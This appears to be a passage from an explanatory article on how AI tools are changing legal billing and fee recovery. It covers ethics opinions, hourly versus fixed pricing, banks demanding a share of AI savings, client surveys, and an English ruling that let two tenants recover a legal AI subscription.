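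The Virginia State Bar's Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 (2025) is more favorable to firms. It treats time as only one factor in whether a fee is reasonable, so a lawyer does not automatically have to lower a fixed price because AI sped up the work. The California State Bar's November 2025 draft opinion on flat fees notes that large firms increasingly use them as legal technology improves.

Opinion 512 treats the cost of AI tools much like other office costs. A general subscription is overhead, which the firm's rates should already cover unless the client has agreed otherwise. If a supplier charges the firm for each use, for example to review one client's documents, the firm may pass on the actual cost but should explain this to the client beforehand. Lawyers generally can't bill a client for learning to use a tool that they will use across their clients' work, but they may if the client asks for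 a particular tool and agrees to pay for the learning time.

These rules can also help a losing opponent. Under *Hensley*, the winning lawyers must leave out hours they could not properly charge to their own client. If Brownstein had charged for hours that AI had saved, Flux Drive would have had a strong objection to paying for them, but it had no evidence that Brownstein had done so.

### Why hourly billing sets firms and clients at odds

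Take the invented motion that needs 40 hours without AI and 30 with it, and assume that every lawyer charges $500 an hour.

| Arrangement | Client pays | Firm earns per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours without AI, at $500 | $20,000 | $500 |
| 30 hours with AI, at $500 | $15,000 | $500 |
| 30 hours with AI, at $667 | about $20,000 | $667 |
| Fixed price of $20,000, 30 hours with AI | $20,000 | $667 |
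| Fixed price of $17,500, 30 hours with AI | $17,500 | $583 |

If the hourly rate stays the same, the client gets the whole saving, and the firm loses $5,000 in revenue and has to pay for the software. The firm gains only if it can bill the 10 hours it saved to other clients, which is hard unless it is already turning work away. A firm that bills by the hour therefore has little financial reason to work faster, unless it expects to lose clients to firms that do.

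A fixed price of $20,000 gives the firm a strong incentive to use AI well, but the firm keeps the entire gain until the client negotiates a lower price, such as $17,500, that splits the gain between them.

The leverage model makes the problem especially serious for large firms. Under this model, the partners who own the firm profit from the difference between what associates (junior lawyers) cost and what the firm charges for their time. Associates do much of the research, document review and first drafting, which are the tasks AI speeds up most. Andrew Hogan, an English barrister who specializes in legal costs, expects AI to weaken the link between time and fees first in repetitive, document-heavy work.

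A firm can also raise its rates, as in the third row of the table. Associates at the largest US firms charged an average of $798 an hour in 2026, up 33 percent since 2023, while partners' rates rose 29 percent, according to figures from the legal technology company Persuit in Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026). Persuit runs a platform on which companies invite law firms to bid for work, so it has an interest in making ordinary rates look high, but rates have clearly risen.

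A 33 percent increase in hourly rates cancels out a 25 percent cut in hours. At the 2023 rate of about $600, 100 associate hours cost $60,000. At the 2026 rate of about $798, 75 hours cost $59,850. A 25 percent cut is within the range that the student trial of Vincent AI and o1-preview measured, so even a firm that passed on every saved hour could charge a client about the same as three years earlier.

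This doesn't show that firms raised their rates to keep the savings from AI. Large firms were already raising rates quickly before they had these tools, and salaries and other costs have also risen. Nor have total hours fallen. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* (2025) describes a Citigroup survey of more than 200 firms, including 80 of the 100 largest by revenue. In the first nine months of 2025, demand for legal work grew 1.9 percent, rates 9.6 percent and revenue 11.3 percent, so most of the revenue growth came from higher rates.

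### What the banks told their law firms

Three Wall Street banks put the matter to their lawyers in 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Human Resources Director summarizes. They asked for somewhat different things:

- Goldman Sachs asked firms to disclose how much time AI was saving them, and expected to share in the savings.
- Citigroup began asking firms to bid for work and to explain in their bids how much they were saving through AI. Adam Meshel, its global head of legal, expected a new working model based on this within about a year.
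- Morgan Stanley planned to put most of its outside legal work through competitive bidding and alternatives to hourly billing, such as fixed fees, by the end of 2026.

Meshel told the Financial Times that if AI had reduced the hours on a matter, "our expectation is for costs to come down significantly per transaction". Eric Grossman, Morgan Stanley's general counsel, said top lawyers' pay had long depended on associates billing many hours, and called this model "extraordinarily unstable".

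Goldman's request may be the hardest to answer, though it looks the simplest. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) describes research by the training company BARBRI, which interviewed ten leaders at nine firms. Nearly every firm had given its lawyers AI tools, but almost none could produce a solid figure for what the tools had changed. The sample is very small, and BARBRI sells training to law firms. But the finding is plausible, because a firm that never measured how long a task took without AI can't work out how much time AI saves.

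Competitive bidding mostly avoids this problem. A bank that receives bids of $20,000, $17,000 and $15,000 for the same motion doesn't have to know how many hours each firm expects to save. The bank still needs firms of similar quality and a task it can describe well in advance. Describing the task is easier for a routine loan agreement than for a lawsuit whose length depends on what the other side does.

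The banks' demands are part of a wider change. 9fin, a news service covering debt markets, reports that large clients have begun asking for fee cuts because of AI, though the talks are at an early stage and the amounts are hard to quantify. A restructuring partner at a law firm told 9fin that questions about AI savings now come up "in almost every pitch". Companies can also threaten to do the work themselves. Harris-Davison (2026), in *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI*, reports that corporate clients increasingly use in-house lawyers and AI tools for work they would once have sent to outside firms.

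So far, the pressure has changed what clients ask for more than how they pay. Gretta Rusanow, who heads advisory services in the Citi group that serves law firms, told the Financial Times that firms had not yet made a formal, firm-wide move away from hourly billing. She thought such a move was likely, probably to a mixture of fixed fees for routine work and hourly billing for complex work. More than 70 percent of firms that answered a survey in Best Law Firms' *Clients Want the AI Future Now. Are Firms Dragging Their Feet?* said they offer alternatives to hourly billing, most often flat fees. But ComplexDiscovery's *We Wanted Smarter Legal Tech, but Instead Got an Expensive Dependency* cites a 2026 report by Thomson Reuters and Georgetown Law that called the tension between AI and hourly billing "almost absurd" and found that 90 percent of legal spending still goes through standard hourly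 arrangements.

### Whether clients have seen savings

Nearly 60 percent of in-house legal professionals in a 2025 survey had noticed no savings from their outside lawyers' use of AI, and 58 percent said that firms had not adjusted their prices to reflect it, ComplexDiscovery reports. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, and Everlaw, which sells software for managing evidence, surveyed 657 people in 30 countries.

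Figures from Axiom look worse for law firms. According to its research on general counsel, only 6 percent of firms pass on efficiency gains through lower fees, while 34 percent charge more for work done with AI. The other 60 percent presumably do neither, which fits the first survey fairly well. Axiom supplies companies with lawyers as an alternative to traditional firms, so it benefits when companies think those firms overcharge.

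Both surveys measure what clients noticed, and a saving can be hard to notice. A client whose firm bills 75 hours at $798 instead of 100 hours at $600 sees almost the same total. At the new rate, 100 hours would have cost $79,800, so the client did benefit from the shorter hours, but only someone who knew how long the work would otherwise have taken could tell. A company could get a better answer by comparing its own bills for similar tasks before and after its firms adopted AI, looking at hours and rates separately.

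Surveys of how much time lawyers save don't show whether clients pay less. In Everlaw's 2025 survey of people who work with electronic evidence, nearly half said that generative AI saves them one to five hours a week. ComplexDiscovery puts this at more than 30 working days a year, which is right for someone who saves five hours every week, but someone who saves one hour a week saves only six or seven days a year. The time saved doesn't lower a client's bill if the lawyer spends it on other billable work for that client.

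LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026) has a title that overstates the evidence. The LexisNexis research it cites found that 94 percent of lawyers use AI for legal work and that 55 percent expect it to change billing, but neither figure shows who has kept the savings so far. Clients have good reason to suspect that firms have kept much of the savings, but the total amount is still unknown.

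### The firms' case and the clients' case

Law firms have spent heavily on AI. Their technology spending grew 9.7 percent in 2025, probably one of the industry's fastest increases ever, according to the Thomson Reuters and Georgetown report. Law360's *As Law Firms Race To Adopt AI, Cost Concerns Grow* describes firm leaders under pressure to adopt expensive tools with no obvious way to do so cost-effectively. If clients received all the savings, a firm would be spending money on tools that reduce its income.

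This is a fair argument for recovering the cost of the tools, but that cost may be small compared with hourly rates. As a hypothetical example, if AI software cost a firm $6,000 a year per lawyer and each lawyer billed 1,600 hours, the firm would need to charge $3.75 more per hour to cover it. Average associate rates at the largest firms have risen by about $200 an hour since 2023. Training and supervision would add to the $3.75, but probably not enough to account for most of the rise.

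A better argument for firms is that they are responsible for errors. An undetected mistake in a brief can lead to a court sanction or a malpractice claim, and this risk does not fall just because the work takes fewer hours. If a firm does a job in 30 hours instead of 40 but carries the same risk, it has some reason to charge more per hour.

The most ambitious argument is that clients are buying a result. A motion that gets a client out of a lawsuit is worth the same to that client whether it took 40 hours or 4. Hogan thinks AI will draw much more attention to the value of legal work, rather than the time it takes. Lawyers who agree would prefer fixed prices or fees that depend on the outcome.

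Clients can answer that the value of legal work usually sets only an upper limit on its price. A print shop with a fast photocopier could not charge what hand copying used to cost, because another shop would charge less. If several firms can get the same result with AI, competition should push the price towards what the work costs, including a normal profit and an allowance for risk. Clients can also point out that firms chose to bill by the hour for decades. Clients paid for the extra hours when a case took longer than expected, so it seems reasonable for them to gain when the work takes less time.

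On balance, clients who pay by the hour have the better claim to the savings, because Opinion 512 forbids charging for time nobody spent. A firm that wants more for its risk or investment can openly ask for a higher rate, and the client can refuse. When the price is fixed, neither side has an obvious right to the savings, but a well-informed client who can choose among firms will probably get much of them over time. Small clients who rarely hire lawyers will find it harder to get a share than a large client like Citigroup.

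The savings may also be smaller than lawyers and clients hope. Lawfare argues that when both sides in a lawsuit get more productive tools, each may simply do more. When documents became digital, parties didn't spend less on exchanging evidence, because they used the greater volume to burden their opponents. If AI lets a firm write a motion in 30 hours instead of 40, but the other side uses AI to file a second motion that takes another 30 hours to answer, the client may pay for 60 hours.

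### How a client's bargain can reach the losing side

A losing opponent takes no part in these negotiations but can still benefit from them. If a client negotiates its firm's rate down from $600 to $500 and then wins a fee award, the bill the judge sees will normally show $500. A client that expects the other side to pay has less reason to bargain hard, but early in a case it can't be sure of winning, or of recovering its fees if it does.

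Fixed prices complicate this because the judge still starts from the lodestar. Suppose the client agrees to pay $20,000 for the motion and the firm finishes it in 30 hours with AI. At $500 an hour, the lodestar is $15,000. If the judge awards that amount, the client still pays the other $5,000, which is the part of the saving that the firm kept.

Now suppose the client had negotiated a fixed price of $12,000 for the same 30 hours. The loser would argue that it should not have to pay $15,000 for work that cost the winner $12,000. American law is unclear on this point, even though the argument sounds obviously right. In *Blanchard v. Bergeron* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a client's agreement to pay a percentage of any winnings does not cap a fee award under the federal civil rights statute. Fee awards under other statutes, including Colorado's, can follow different rules. A losing party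 should at least ask what the client agreed to pay.

Firms that move to fixed prices may stop keeping careful time records because they no longer need them for billing. A client that wins its case and asks its opponent to pay its legal fees could then struggle to document the hours. Firms that might seek fees from an opponent should keep recording their time, however they charge the client. In Law360's *4 Tips For Using AI To Max Fee Awards*, lawyers at Crowell & Moring advise colleagues who handle commercial lease disputes in New York to set up an efficient billing structure and to verify AI-generated research and calculations, partly to recover more of their fees.

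The banks' bidding could eventually help losing parties too. Judges ask what a reasonable client would pay, and they could estimate that much better from fixed market prices for standard motions than from hourly bills. If several firms regularly offered a motion to dismiss for $15,000, a party facing a $40,000 bill for a similar one would have the kind of specific comparison that Flux Drive lacked. Most bids are confidential, but an expert who has handled many of them could describe the usual range.

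Rong and Wang presumably had far less bargaining power with Brownstein than a bank would have. In cases like theirs, the judge may be the first person with real power over the price to review the bill.

### Two tenants and a £1,488 subscription

Three weeks after the Tenth Circuit's decision, an English High Court judge ordered a landlord to reimburse two tenants for the AI research tool they had used to win their case against it. Mr Justice Sweeting made the order in *Foster and Hitchens v Wargrave on Thames Housing Association Ltd*.

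The tenants, Linda Foster and Richard Hitchens, are in their seventies. Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* reports that they had stopped using their underfloor heating, which they believed was unsafe, and stopped paying their electricity charge. Their landlord, a housing association, said that the charge also covered electricity for communal areas and that the tenants had broken their tenancy agreement. The landlord won a possession order, which allows a landlord to take back a home, but the judge suspended it. On appeal, Sweeting decided that the agreement did not let the landlord use that charge to recover the cost of communal electricity. Both sides then accepted that the order could not stand and that the tenants should be awarded their costs.

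The tenants could not get legal aid or afford a lawyer. Lee writes that they borrowed from Hitchens's brother and paid £124 a month for twelve months, £1,488 in all, for a specialist legal AI agent. They used it to find earlier cases, research the law and prepare their arguments.

No earlier decision directly covered such a claim. *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026) explains the judge's reasoning. English rules let successful litigants in person (LiPs), meaning people who represent themselves, recover payments for legal services. Sweeting held that the subscription was not a payment for legal services, because the tenants had bought a tool to do their own legal work and nobody had provided them with such services.

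That left the possibility that it was a disbursement, an expense of running the case that the loser may have to repay. The housing association said it was overhead, like an office computer, and warned that allowing it would widen the range of expenses people without lawyers can claim. Sweeting replied that AI did not create a new category. He applied the ordinary test of whether the expense really is a disbursement and whether it was reasonable and proportionate, as courts had done with earlier technology such as platforms for exchanging electronic documents.

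Several facts helped the tenants. They stood to lose their home, and their appeal depended on the meaning of a contract, which is the sort of question legal research can answer. The subscription was to a specialist legal product, and they had bought it specifically for this case. The judge pointed out that they had not used a general or free chatbot. Their arguments were careful and they won on the main issue, so the judge was satisfied that the tool had made "a real contribution to the proper presentation" of their case.

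Sweeting also thought it would be odd if lawyers could use their firms' AI tools in a lawsuit while people without lawyers were in effect shut out from similar ones. The comparison is reasonable, though the tools are paid for differently. A law firm spreads its subscription across all its clients through its hourly rates, so a losing opponent already contributes to it. People without lawyers don't charge hourly rates, so if the court refuses their claim for the cost of the tool, they pay for it themselves.

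The ruling is narrower than headlines might suggest. Sweeting stressed that AI subscriptions will not automatically be recoverable in similar cases. A claim would be weaker if the person already had the subscription for other purposes, or if their AI-written arguments wasted the court's time. It is unclear whether a subscription to a general chatbot would be recoverable. Its lower price makes it easier to call proportionate, but the judge gave the tenants credit for choosing a specialist tool.

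He allowed the tenants the full price of the software but, Lee reports, substantially reduced their claim for the hours they spent using it. Under English rules, litigants in person normally recover only a low hourly rate for their work unless they can prove that they lost money by doing it.

Even so, the housing association probably paid less than it would have if the tenants had hired a lawyer. At £250 an hour, £1,488 buys about six hours of a solicitor's time, which would hardly be enough to prepare an appeal.

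Other people whose opponents use AI have fared worse. Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* describes long and often meritless challenges, in landlord and tenant disputes among others, that strain budgets and mix real grievances with invented law. Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*, reports that Lord Justice Birss, the incoming head of civil justice in England and Wales, has suggested a strict page limit to help judges cope with claims that people without lawyers draft using AI. AI makes such claims cheaper to bring but more expensive to answer. Sweeting's test at least doesn't help the people who bring them, since they would have to win and show that the tool contributed something useful.

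American courts would probably not have reimbursed the subscription. Fee-shifting rules generally cover lawyers' fees, and in *Kay v. Ehrler* (1991) the Supreme Court refused a fee award under the civil rights statute even to a lawyer who had represented himself. The other expenses that a winner can usually recover in federal court do not include research software. If Rong and Wang had used an AI tool to win their own dismissal without Brownstein, Flux Drive would probably have owed them almost nothing.
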